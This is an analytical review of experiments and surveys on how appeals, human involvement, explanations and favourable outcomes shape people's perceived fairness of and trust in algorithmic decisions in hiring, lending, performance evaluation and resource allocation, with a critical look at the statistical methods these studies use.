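Giving people slight control over an algorithm may be enough to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted how real students had ranked in a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. In a laboratory study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by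 up to 10 points. A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

A two-point adjustment can correct little of a typical error of 17.5 points, so a wish to correct errors doesn't explain these choices well. Nor does a wish for respect, because the model was not judging the participants and nobody was listening to them. They may simply have liked having some control over the result. This matters for research on appeals because people who value a right equally, regardless of how much it can correct, may want respect or may just want some control.

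The effect carried over to later choices. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 participants a method for making ten forecasts. Participants then learned how accurate the forecasts had been. For the next ten, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how badly they might do.

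These participants were users, and control that satisfies users may not help the people the algorithm judges. In Newman and colleagues' study, letting a human resources team slightly adjust the bonuses an algorithm set did not make them seem fairer, perhaps because the employees who would receive the bonuses had no control over them.

### An appeal against a refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested appeals from an observer's perspective by asking 267 people to read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected using AI. The researchers varied at random whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee oversaw the system, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether and how Kim could contest the decision. Kim either had no way to contest it, could raise objections and add information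 for the same system to consider, or could ask a human for a completely new decision.

Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations raised perceived informational fairness and that a right to contest the decision raised perceived procedural fairness, which they measured with Colquitt's seven items on a scale from −3 to 3. The two forms of appeal did not differ significantly. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The Bayes factor was 7.43, which means the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested.

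The option to appeal affected the seven items by very different amounts, with by far the largest effect on the item about correctability. Like other answers about rules, this effect may show only that participants had noticed whether Kim could appeal. The items about voice and influence are more informative.

| Item | No appeal | Reconsideration by the same system | New decision by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
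| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal raised voice ratings by at least a point, but they stayed below zero, so on average participants still disagreed that Kim had a say. Many wanted a conversation with someone at the bank who could consider Kim's circumstances. Yurrita and colleagues also asked directly about overall fairness but did not report whether an appeal improved the answers.

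Other studies suggest that the design of an appeal matters. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) found that none of the appeals they designed made decisions seem fairer. In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, people who imagined being refused a loan cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. In Yurrita and colleagues' own study, 47 participants mentioned speed as an advantage of leaving humans out, while 75 asked for more human involvement.

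### Choosing between hiring systems

Yurrita and colleagues' participants did not know how often the bank's system was wrong, so we cannot tell from their answers how much they cared about having errors corrected and how much about being treated with respect. In their 2026 experiment with American job seekers, Wang and colleagues varied the error rate as well. Each of the 1,919 participants saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. About three-quarters said that an AI system had evaluated them before.

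The method is called conjoint analysis. Researchers describe each option as a bundle of attributes, set every attribute at random, and work out from people's choices how much each one matters. Here there were six: who decides, the error rate, an explanation, a human assessor on request from the start (the opt-out), a human re-review after rejection (the appeal), and an independent bias audit. Because the attributes varied independently, systems with an appeal were on average just like systems without one in every other way. The effect of an appeal is therefore a simple difference:

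share chosen with an appeal − share chosen without one = 0.579 − 0.423 = 0.156

The table gives the effects for all six attributes, based on 30,704 descriptions of systems (1,919 people × 8 choices × 2 systems).

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of being chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 | 0.273 to 0.301 |
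| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 | 0.244 to 0.271 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | not reported |
| Appeal | +0.156 | 0.145 to 0.167 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | 0.118 to 0.140 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | 0.118 to 0.139 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | 0.058 to 0.079 |

Job seekers valued having a human make the decision about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued an appeal a little over half as much. They valued the audit least, perhaps because it checks for bias across groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use. The figures are averages that reflect how strongly people feel as well as how many agree, so an effect of 0.287 does not mean that 28.7% of people want a human to decide.

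### Whether an appeal is worth more when the system errs more

If job seekers wanted appeals only to correct errors, the effect of 0.156 should have been about 0.078 when the error rate was 10% and 0.234 when it was 30%. The effect actually rose by only 0.001 between the two rates.

A noisy study can miss a large effect, so a small, non-significant change does not show that the error rate makes no difference. Wang and colleagues therefore used equivalence tests. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They then ran one test to rule out a rise of 0.05 or more and another to rule out a fall of that size. An attribute passes both tests at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

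| Attribute | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The result for appeals is precise enough to limit how much correction could matter. Even if the true rise were 0.022, the top of the interval, correction would account for only roughly a seventh of an appeal's effect at an error rate of 20%. This assumes that people think an appeal works equally well at every error rate. The evidence about audits is weaker, since a rise of 0.032 would be nearly half of an audit's effect.

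Human involvement was the exception, but its effect was smaller at the highest error rate, the opposite of the error-correction prediction. It raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, by 0.289 when it rejected 20% of them and by 0.239 when it rejected 30%. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people value humans less when software makes more mistakes, because the drop depends on whether the effect is measured in probabilities or odds. The published averages imply that giving a human the decision raised the share choosing a system from about 45% to 74% at the 10% error rate and from about 20% to 44% at the 30% rate. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but the odds roughly tripled in both cases. When the researchers analysed odds, the drop was no longer significant (p = .21).

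Another comparison counts against error correction as the explanation. A person who decides after the AI makes suggestions can see every application, including those the AI would reject. A person who decides after the AI has screened the applicants sees only those who passed, so they cannot rescue anyone the AI wrongly rejected. Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only 0.030, and the preference did not grow as errors became more common. Either they cared little about rescuing wrongly rejected applicants or they did not notice the difference between the two arrangements.

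### Whether respect is the reason

These results are hard to explain by a simple wish to correct errors, but that does not show that respect explains them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tell participants how well appeals worked, so participants may have wanted errors corrected but doubted that an appeal in an error-prone system would do it. Some may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

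Participants in a hurry may also have just counted each system's advantages, giving an appeal the same credit whatever the error rate. Judging from the payment figures, they took about five minutes on average to make eight choices and answer the other questions. Counting advantages would produce the same flat pattern even among people who, given time to think, would want an appeal mainly to correct mistakes. Consistent with this, most attributes combined nearly additively. For example, an appeal was worth only 0.025 more when a human was already involved, and this difference was not significant in the analysis of odds.

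People may also want an appeal because they distrust unaccountable power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people care about a system's right to decide as well as its accuracy, and that the law should therefore guarantee a way to challenge decisions, an impartial review and effective remedies. On this view, an applicant could want an appeal even if the system was very accurate and its operator treated her politely.

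Researchers could narrow down these possibilities by telling participants how often appeals succeed. If participants found an appeal that reversed 1% of wrongful rejections as attractive as one that reversed 60%, it would be very unlikely that they valued appeals for correcting errors. Researchers could also vary whether the reviewer replies personally or sends a standard message. People who want respect should care about the reply, while people who want accountability should care more about whether the reviewer is independent of the employer.

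The choices were also hypothetical. Participants had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would have refused both, and they didn't have to spend the time and effort that a real appeal takes. People don't always act on such opinions, either. On five-point scales, the same job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of making hiring decisions this way at 2.85.

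### Why human involvement mattered in only one of the studies

Human involvement had one of the largest effects in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Yurrita and colleagues detected no effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because Yurrita and colleagues had about 130 people in each group. A study of that size could have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, but probably not a large one.

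The main difference is in what the human did. Kim's bank had a "hybrid" process in which an employee stepped in only when the AI had low confidence in its decision. Participants did not learn whether anyone had looked at Kim's application and could reasonably assume that nobody had. Wang and colleagues' participants read that a "human decides". People may care mostly about who has the authority to decide and give little credit to a person who only checks the software's work. A 2020 experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu supports this. According to Yurrita and colleagues, a human supervised each of the algorithm's decisions in that experiment, and this did not make the process seem fairer either.

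When AI screened applicants first, anyone it rejected would never reach a human, much like a loan applicant whom the bank's AI refused with high confidence. Job seekers still found this arrangement far more attractive than AI alone. The wording "human decides" may have been especially persuasive because it put a human at the end of the process.

The studies also measured different things. Yurrita and colleagues asked whether the procedure was fair, while Wang and colleagues asked which system people would prefer for themselves. An applicant might prefer a human without thinking him fairer, because she hopes to charm him, as some of Claudy and colleagues' participants did. Yurrita and colleagues' participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved. The conjoint results are therefore good evidence of what job seekers want, but only indirect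 evidence of what they think is fair.

Finally, Wang and colleagues had participants compare systems side by side, whereas Yurrita and colleagues showed each participant only one. People notice a feature more easily when they can see an alternative without it, as Binns and colleagues found with styles of explanation. To settle the matter, researchers could describe systems in which a human checks uncertain cases, checks every case or makes the decision, and ask the same people about both fairness and preference.

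### What the law provides

Laws differ in how closely they match these preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, within limits, from decisions made by software alone, and lets them request human intervention and dispute the result. These rights are close to what job seekers valued most. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but an early draft of the member states' compromise left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the proposed changes were not yet law. The EU AI Act requires companies to ensure human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but it does not entitle applicants to a new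 decision. Its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Steptoe, *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*), but in May 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to change the timetable (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). The EU Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to an explanation and a human review of important decisions, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires a bias audit, the safeguard that job seekers valued least. Employers must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues note that the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. An audit can still protect applicants in a way that an appeal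 cannot, because one rejected person cannot see whether the software rejects older applicants more often.

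## How perceived fairness is thought to produce trust, and what surveys show

Explanations and appeals can make a procedure seem fairer, and employers who pay for them usually hope that people will also trust the system. But an applicant might think a ranking procedure perfectly fair and still doubt that the software ranks applicants well. Psychologists have a theory of how judgements about fairness could lead to trust, and researchers have looked for the same connection in people's opinions of software, mostly with surveys.

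### Fairness as a shortcut

The psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed fairness heuristic theory to explain how people deal with authorities such as managers and judges. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. The theory starts from a dilemma. People who accept an authority can gain things they could not get alone, but they also give it the chance to exploit or exclude them. They would like to know whether it is trustworthy, and usually they cannot find out. According to the theory, they get round the problem in four steps:

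1. A person realises that she depends on an authority whose intentions she cannot check.
2. She looks at something easier to observe, such as whether the authority listens to people and applies the same rules to everyone.
3. She quickly forms an overall judgement of its fairness, based largely on what she learns first.
4. She then uses this judgement as a substitute for knowing whether the authority is trustworthy. She interprets later events in the light of it, until something surprising makes her think again.

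For example, an employee whose new manager asks for her views in the first week may later blame a small pay rise on a tight budget. A colleague the manager ignored may take the same rise as an insult.

The theory implies that early experiences count for more than later ones, and that people who cannot see the procedure will judge the authority by its outcomes. It also implies that procedures matter most to people who know least about the authority. Nguyen and Connolly (2025), in *Employees' Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation*, argue that people are often uncertain about AI systems, so procedural fairness should matter a good deal to them.

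Lindermayr and colleagues also draw on the theory, but use it to explain how people judge fairness without examining the whole system. Their provisional framework reverses the order, with trust in the developer or institution shaping the fairness judgement. They add that accepting a system may later change how fair it seems. All these influences could operate at once, and a survey that measures fairness and trust on the same day cannot easily separate them.

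### What carries over to software

A job applicant cannot inspect a screening program, so she is uncertain about it and has as much reason to want a shortcut as an employee with a new manager. But the shortcut only works if she can observe the procedure. A litigant can watch whether a judge listens to her, whereas an applicant who uploads a CV sees a web form and, some weeks later, a result. If the theory is right, the applicant will instead rely on what she does know, such as the result, the employer's reputation or what other applicants say.

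Her worry about exploitation applies less clearly to the program. She may fear that the employer bought it to save money at her expense, or that it will misread her CV. A fair procedure seems to be better evidence about the employer's motives than about the program's accuracy. Leventhal's rules include accuracy, but a company can apply a useless test consistently, without prejudice and with a right of appeal.

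Users and decision subjects also differ in how much they need a shortcut. A recruiter who works with a ranking tool every day learns whether the people it recommends turn out well, so she can judge its ability directly. A rejected applicant learns almost nothing about the tool's ability. The theory therefore suggests that fairness judgements should influence decision subjects' trust more than experienced users' trust, but this inference needs testing.

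Relying on an early judgement is also risky when the vendor can change the software. A recruiter who decided in January that a tool was fair may still think so in June, after an update has changed how it scores people.

### How a path model works

Most of the evidence comes from structural equation models. In these models, researchers estimate each opinion from several questionnaire items, draw arrows to show which opinion they assume affects which, and then calculate the strength of every arrow, or path. The simplest model of fairness, trust and intention needs two equations:

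trust = a × fairness + error

intention = b × trust + c′ × fairness + error

Researchers usually standardise the scores, so if a is 0.5, people who are one standard deviation higher on fairness are, on average, half a standard deviation higher on trust. The path b is how much intention varies with trust among people who think the system equally fair. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, the part of the relationship between fairness and intention that runs through trust. If b is 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The remaining part, c′, is the direct effect, and the total effect is a × b + c′.

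Researchers also report the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in people's trust scores that the model accounts for. A model with a high share predicts trust well within the sample, but it may still have the direction of cause and effect wrong.

When a model includes several kinds of fairness, each path is estimated with ratings of the other kinds held constant. The path from procedural fairness to trust therefore shows how trust varies with perceived procedural fairness among people who think the outcomes equally fair. Researchers cannot make this comparison with a survey that asks only one question about fairness.

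### Surveys about fairness in general

Many surveys ask only about fairness in general. Starke and colleagues found that research on perceptions of algorithms concentrates on the fairness of outcomes, and that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" narrowly, to mean which facts about a person an algorithm uses.

In the largest of these surveys, *The public perceptions of algorithmic decision-making systems*, Aysolmaz and colleagues (2023) fitted a path model to the answers of 2,612 Dutch citizens. In this model, concern about transparency affects how fair, accountable and respectful of privacy people think a system is. These perceptions affect trust and perceived usefulness, which in turn affect the intention to adopt the system.

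The sample is much better than the samples of volunteers and crowd workers used in most of this research. Müller, Aysolmaz and Meacham invited 3,241 randomly selected members of a household panel in 2019, and 84% responded, according to the published record of the data, *Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* (2020). Each person considered one type of system, chosen at random. The survey covered five uses of algorithms, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Transparancy concerns affect how people perceive and trust AI* (2023).

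The questions are less satisfactory, because the answers provide little evidence about procedural fairness. Respondents rated 16 statements, two of which concern fairness: that the system "in general would treat me fairly" and that it "would be objective". A person could agree with the first because she expected a good result, a sound procedure or polite treatment. Objectivity is closer to procedure, but it is also the quality that people most readily attribute to software. Neither statement mentions voice, appeals or the correction of mistakes.

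The measures of trust and intention also overlap. One of the intention statements, "I would be willing to let this system help me", is close to the definition of trust and would fit almost as well in a trust questionnaire. Someone who says that the system makes good decisions and would not harm her will probably also say that she would let it help her. A path from trust to intention is therefore partly a result of the wording.

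Large samples also make such models harder to interpret. With 2,612 people, any correlation above about 0.04 is statistically significant, even though two measures correlated at 0.04 share less than 0.2% of their variance. The size of a path therefore matters far more than its statistical significance.

Donghee Shin, a communication researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about algorithms that recommend content on digital platforms. Users who thought these algorithms were fairer, more accountable, more transparent and easier to interpret also thought they were more trustworthy and useful. This finding again concerns fairness in general. The stakes are also lower than in hiring, because a reader can scroll past an article she dislikes. She can also judge the quality of the recommendations herself, so she has less need for a shortcut to decide whether to trust them.

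In *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, Shin (2021) turned from fairness to explanations and their "causability", meaning how well people can understand them. Explaining why a service recommended certain news articles was associated with greater trust, while understanding the explanations gave users emotional confidence. This suggests that an explanation nobody understands will do little for trust, which may be what happened when Kizilcec's students were shown their raw marks.

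Researchers have used the same design for health applications. *The Impact of AI Perceived Transparency on Trust in AI Recommendations* places perceived fairness and a sense of control between transparency and trust, and allows the links to vary with people's privacy concerns. Perceived fairness here is one of several favourable opinions about an application, and people who hold one tend to hold the others.

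### Procedural fairness and AI performance reviews

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Nguyen and Connolly surveyed 291 people about the use of AI to evaluate employees' performance. They recruited respondents through social media, their own contacts and research visits. Respondents gave separate ratings for distributive, procedural and informational fairness, and rated their trust in the AI, in their organisation and in its managers. Nguyen and Connolly analysed the 140 respondents from six Asian countries separately from the 151 in twelve mostly European and North American ones.

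The table shows the paths from each kind of fairness to each kind of trust. An asterisk marks the statistically significant paths (p < .001).

| Kind of fairness | Trust in AI: East | Trust in AI: West | Trust in organisation: East | Trust in organisation: West | Trust in managers: East | Trust in managers: West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.46* | 0.53* | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
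| Procedural | 0.36* | 0.23* | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Informational | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.44* | 0.53* | 0.46* | 0.55* |

Among people who thought the AI's outcomes equally fair, those who thought its procedure fairer trusted it more. This supports the claim about procedural fairness more directly than the Dutch survey or Shin's models can. Distributive fairness had a stronger path to trust than procedural fairness in both samples, although the gap of 0.10 among the 140 Eastern respondents could easily be due to chance.

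The results also link procedural fairness to trust in the tool, but show no significant link to trust in the organisation or its managers. The pattern was reversed for informational fairness. An employer might conclude that good procedures will earn trust for the software but not for the company, which would need to give good explanations.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions. One procedural item, "The procedures for using AI in performance evaluation would be free from bias", is about the AI, while an informational item beginning "My employer would provide clear information" is about the employer. People who expect honesty from their employer will naturally say they trust it. To find out whether the kind of fairness matters, researchers could swap the subjects, asking whether the AI system itself would explain its ratings and whether the employer would choose and supervise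 the system fairly. Shin's finding that explanations are associated with trust in a news service is consistent with this, because the service itself supplied the explanations.

Nguyen and Connolly also dropped the first three of their seven procedural items because they fitted poorly with the rest. If they kept the order of Colquitt's questionnaire, which they had adapted, those three items were about voice, influence over the outcome and consistency. The shortened scale would then leave out voice, which is central to much of the psychology of procedural fairness. It would also keep an item about accurate information that is very similar to one of the trust items, that AI "can be trusted to provide accurate information".

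This overlap may be one reason the model predicts trust in the AI so well. It explained 54% of the variance in trust among Eastern men and 67% among Eastern women, with Western men and women in between. Models of attitudes rarely explain this much variance unless the questionnaires measure closely related things.

In the Eastern sample, procedural fairness was more strongly linked to trust in the AI among the 80 women (path coefficient 0.55) than among the 60 men (0.11). Nguyen and Connolly suggest that women rely more on formal procedures where men hold most of the power and informal influence works against women. But the groups were small, and the Western sample showed no such difference (0.21 for women and 0.31 for men). Among Western men, procedural fairness was also associated with trust in the organisation (0.37) and in managers (0.35), so the main pattern did not hold for everyone.

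The study did not measure whether people intended to use the AI or accept its ratings. Its final outcome was affective commitment, an employee's emotional attachment to the organisation. Multiplying the paths shows how little of this attachment ran through trust in the AI:

- procedural fairness → trust in AI → commitment: 0.36 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04 in the East and 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 in the West;
- informational fairness → trust in managers → commitment: 0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27 in the East and 0.55 × 0.39 ≈ 0.21 in the West.

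If these paths are causal, employers who want loyal staff have more reason to look at how managers explain the system.

### What a path cannot show

All these surveys are cross-sectional, which means that each person answered once. The researchers chose the direction of every arrow before calculating its strength, and the data often fit several directions equally well. If fairness affects intention only by way of trust, then

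correlation of fairness with intention = correlation of fairness with trust × correlation of trust with intention.

But the same equation holds if trust comes first and raises both fairness ratings and intentions. If fairness and trust correlate at 0.6, and trust and intention also correlate at 0.6, both accounts predict a correlation of 0.36 between fairness and intention, so finding that value gives a researcher no statistical reason to prefer one account to the other.

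An indirect effect can also appear when none of the three opinions affects another. Suppose that a general liking for AI correlates 0.8 with each of them, and that they have no other connection. Every pair will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the path model will give

a = 0.64

b = (0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.39

indirect effect = 0.64 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25

This would be highly statistically significant in a sample as large as Nguyen and Connolly's. An employer who believed it might add an appeal to win trust, then find that nobody liked the software any better. Common method variance can have a similar effect.

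General attitudes are a particular worry because few respondents had much experience of the systems. The Dutch statements are about what a system "would" do, and Nguyen and Connolly acknowledge that most of their answers were hypothetical because many employers do not use AI for evaluation. One advantage is that people who have never been rated by an AI cannot be reacting to a bad rating, but they have little to base their answers on except what they already think of AI, their employer or both.

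Nguyen and Connolly found that trust in the organisation and its managers did not predict trust in the AI when fairness ratings were held constant. If employees who trust their employer expect it to use AI fairly, as Lindermayr and colleagues' framework implies, their trust in the employer would already have influenced those ratings. The analysis would then miss any effect that trust in the employer had on trust in the AI through the ratings.

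Surveys can still provide evidence against a theory. If procedural fairness and trust in the AI had been unrelated among people who rated the outcomes equally, it would have been harder to believe that one produces the other. Surveys can also show which relationships are too weak to matter much in practice. But they cannot justify advice such as Aysolmaz's, in Eindhoven University of Technology's summary of the Dutch survey, that organisations can improve adoption by addressing concerns about transparency. The survey found that people with different levels of concern had different opinions, but it did not test whether reducing people's concern would change their opinions.

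### Experiments that change fairness

Experiments can test whether perceived fairness produces trust by randomly assigning people to fairer and less fair systems. A good test of fairness heuristic theory would vary both the procedure and what people know about the system. For example, a study could tell some applicants that the software allows appeals and others that it does not, and show half of each group a long record of its accuracy. If people use fairness as a substitute for knowledge, the option to appeal should raise trust less among those who have seen the record. The experiments closest to this question have varied the fairness of a system's results instead of its procedure.

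Rasel and colleagues describe a study in which people perceived decisions as fairer, and trusted them more, when researchers had made the decisions fairer. Improvements at the upper end of the fairness range made the most difference. This result is consistent with fairness producing trust, but people who see an algorithm treat groups more equally may also conclude that its developers were competent, and trust it for that reason.

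*Trust in Fair Algorithms* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour by asking 103 people to estimate the probability that anonymous Americans had a job, based on facts such as age, education and marital status. For each of ten people, participants made an estimate, saw a statistical model's prediction and could then revise their answer. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus. Half the design used a "fair" model, which was about equally accurate for men (79.4%) and women (79.2%), and half used an "unfair" one, which was more accurate for men (82.0%) than for women (79.2%). Participants saw a chart of these figures.

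The researchers measured reliance by the weight on advice:

weight on advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The weight participants gave the model's prediction is the change in their answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the prediction, capped at 1. If a participant first says 40%, the model predicts 80% and she changes her answer to 60%, the weight is 20 / 40 = 0.5. The average was 0.52 for the fair model and 0.48 for the unfair one (p = .061). Participants then learned whether each person was a man or a woman and could revise their answers again. After this, the unfair model had the higher average, at 0.45 compared with 0.41 for the fair one (p = .052).

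Neither difference is convincing, because regression analyses found no significant effect of fairness on reliance, and Cerrato and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot with too few participants for firm conclusions. The formula also ignores whether people moved toward the model's prediction or away from it. Someone who moved from 40% to 20% when the model predicted 80% would again score 0.5. This matters most in the last round, when people were responding to new information about gender as well as to the model.

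Even a larger version of the study would be hard to interpret as a test of trust in fair systems, because the unfair model was about as accurate as the fair one for women and more accurate for men. Participants who wanted the bonus therefore had a good reason to follow the unfair model, especially when they knew a prediction was about a man. Researchers could check whether reliance on the unfair model rose only for predictions about men. They could also give the two models the same overall accuracy, so that following the fairer one would not lower participants' expected bonus.

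*Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) found clearer effects on trust. In three experiments, participants saw exchanges with ChatGPT that were either unbiased or prejudiced, for example because the salaries in its answers differed by race or gender. Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after seeing the unbiased exchanges. The experiments varied ChatGPT's answers but did not explain how it produced them, so they are more relevant to distributive than to procedural fairness.

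Among Black Americans and women, higher ratings of trustworthiness also accounted for stronger intentions to use language models. As in a survey, the link between trustworthiness and intention may not be causal, because people who already liked ChatGPT may have rated it higher on both.

Trustworthiness did not explain White Americans' or men's intentions to use language models. White Americans were more likely to want to use the models when the prejudiced answers confirmed their implicit racial biases. The same was true of men when the answers matched their implicit gender biases, so a less fair system could appeal more to these participants.

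## Favourable outcomes and earlier trust as rival explanations

An applicant who gets an interview may say in a survey that the software chose fairly, that she trusts it and that she would apply through it again. Her answers would be much the same whether she trusts the software because she thinks well of the procedure, is just pleased with the result, or already trusted software before she applied and judged the procedure in that light.

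Which explanation is right matters to an employer considering an appeal process. If fairness produces trust, an appeal should make applicants trust the software more. If people mostly react to their own results, rejected applicants will distrust the software whatever the employer does. If earlier trust shapes the fairness judgement, the employer might do better to show applicants that the software is accurate.

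### Passing or failing at random

Researchers can isolate the effect of an outcome by assigning it at random. Wang, Harper and Zhu did this in early 2019, when they passed 292 Mechanical Turk workers for the "Master" qualification and failed 287. They also showed some workers an algorithm with nearly equal error rates across groups, and others a biased one that misjudged 10.7% of women but only 2.6% of men.

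Failing the algorithm's test lowered workers' average fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Bias against groups lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Going by the published models, a worker's own result explained about 12% of the variance in the ratings and bias about 2%. On average, workers who had passed a biased algorithm's test gave higher fairness ratings than workers who had failed an unbiased algorithm's test.

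This looks like self-interest, but workers may instead be judging the algorithm's accuracy, which is one of Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure. A worker who knows that she is good at her job and then fails has some reason to think that the algorithm made a mistake. The 153 workers who had expected to fail provide a partial test of this explanation. For them a pass was the surprising result, so it should have made the algorithm seem less accurate. They still rated it as fairer when they passed (p = .02), so doubts about accuracy are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

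The workers also read descriptions of the algorithm that varied in who had built it, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether the organisation published details about it, and whether staff considered each decision. Together, these features explained less than 1% of the variance in fairness ratings. They mattered more in combination with bias, which lowered ratings by about a point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own computer scientists had.

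None of the descriptions offered workers a way to correct their records, learn the reason for a decision or appeal against it, so the results do not establish that people care little about procedures. Even the "high transparency" description only stated that the organisation published details on the web, without showing those details.

### Getting the garden plot

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured the effect of outcomes on trust as well as fairness. They asked 929 adults in Germany to imagine an AI system allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while 40 fictional participants supposedly did the same, and then learned the result. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random. Since every participant experienced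 both kinds of result, a general liking for AI or a habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the differences.

| Rating | Scale | Effect of getting the preferred option | 95% interval | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 1 to 5 | +1.44 | 1.36 to 1.52 | 36% |
| Procedural fairness | 1 to 5 | +0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 21% |
| Acceptance of the decision | 1 to 5 | +0.69 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 17% |
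| Trust | 1 to 5 | +0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 16% |
| Intention to use the system | 1 to 7 | +0.86 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 14% |

Participants distinguished the outcome from the procedure, since a good outcome raised their ratings of distributive fairness much more than their ratings of procedural fairness. But the effect on procedural fairness was still large, and the outcome predicted all five ratings more strongly than any other factor in the experiment.

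Some of this effect may be reasonable, because participants had told the system what they wanted, and getting it was a sign that the system had taken their wishes into account. The researchers used a German version of Colquitt's seven procedural items, which include voice and influence over the outcome. Someone who got the garden plot they asked for could sincerely report more influence than someone who asked for one and didn't get it. Separate results for each item would show how much of the 0.83 points comes from answers like these.

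The researchers also varied what participants learned about the procedure. Some saw a blank screen, some read a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and others got a technical description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everybody's preferences. These differences had no effect on average ratings of fairness, trust, acceptance or intention. They also mattered no more after a bad outcome than after a good one.

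The fair process effect, in which a fair procedure matters most to people who lose, requires a procedure that people consider fairer. These descriptions did not make the procedure seem fairer, so the result does not contradict the effect. The experiment shows that this kind of information did not help people who lost, but it does not show whether a better procedure would have.

All the allocations were hypothetical, and participants knew the AI's decisions would not affect them. A parent who really needed a kindergarten place might react much more strongly to losing it.

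### Real course topics

The same research group also studied a decision with real consequences, the allocation of presentation or project topics to students. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, where students entered their topic preferences in an online tool. The final analysis covered 329 students in 39 courses. Lecturers told students in some courses that an AI would allocate the topics, and in others that the lecturers would do it themselves. In about half the courses, they also said the process was fair.

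The same conventional algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Lecturers who were supposedly allocating them themselves paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. Any difference between the groups would therefore have come from students' beliefs about who or what had made the allocation.

Neither the decider nor the statement about fairness made a detectable difference to students' ratings of procedural fairness or trust. For procedural fairness, the Bayes factors were 0.19 for the decider and 0.18 for the statement, so the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The Bayes factors for trust were similar (0.27 and 0.19). Students who thought their topic was more favourable to them gave much higher ratings of both procedural fairness and trust.

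The link with favourability is less certain here than in the two online experiments, because the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random. Students also rated favourability, fairness and trust in the same questionnaire, so a cheerful student could have rated all three highly. Comparing each student's stated preferences with the topic she received would give a more independent measure of favourability.

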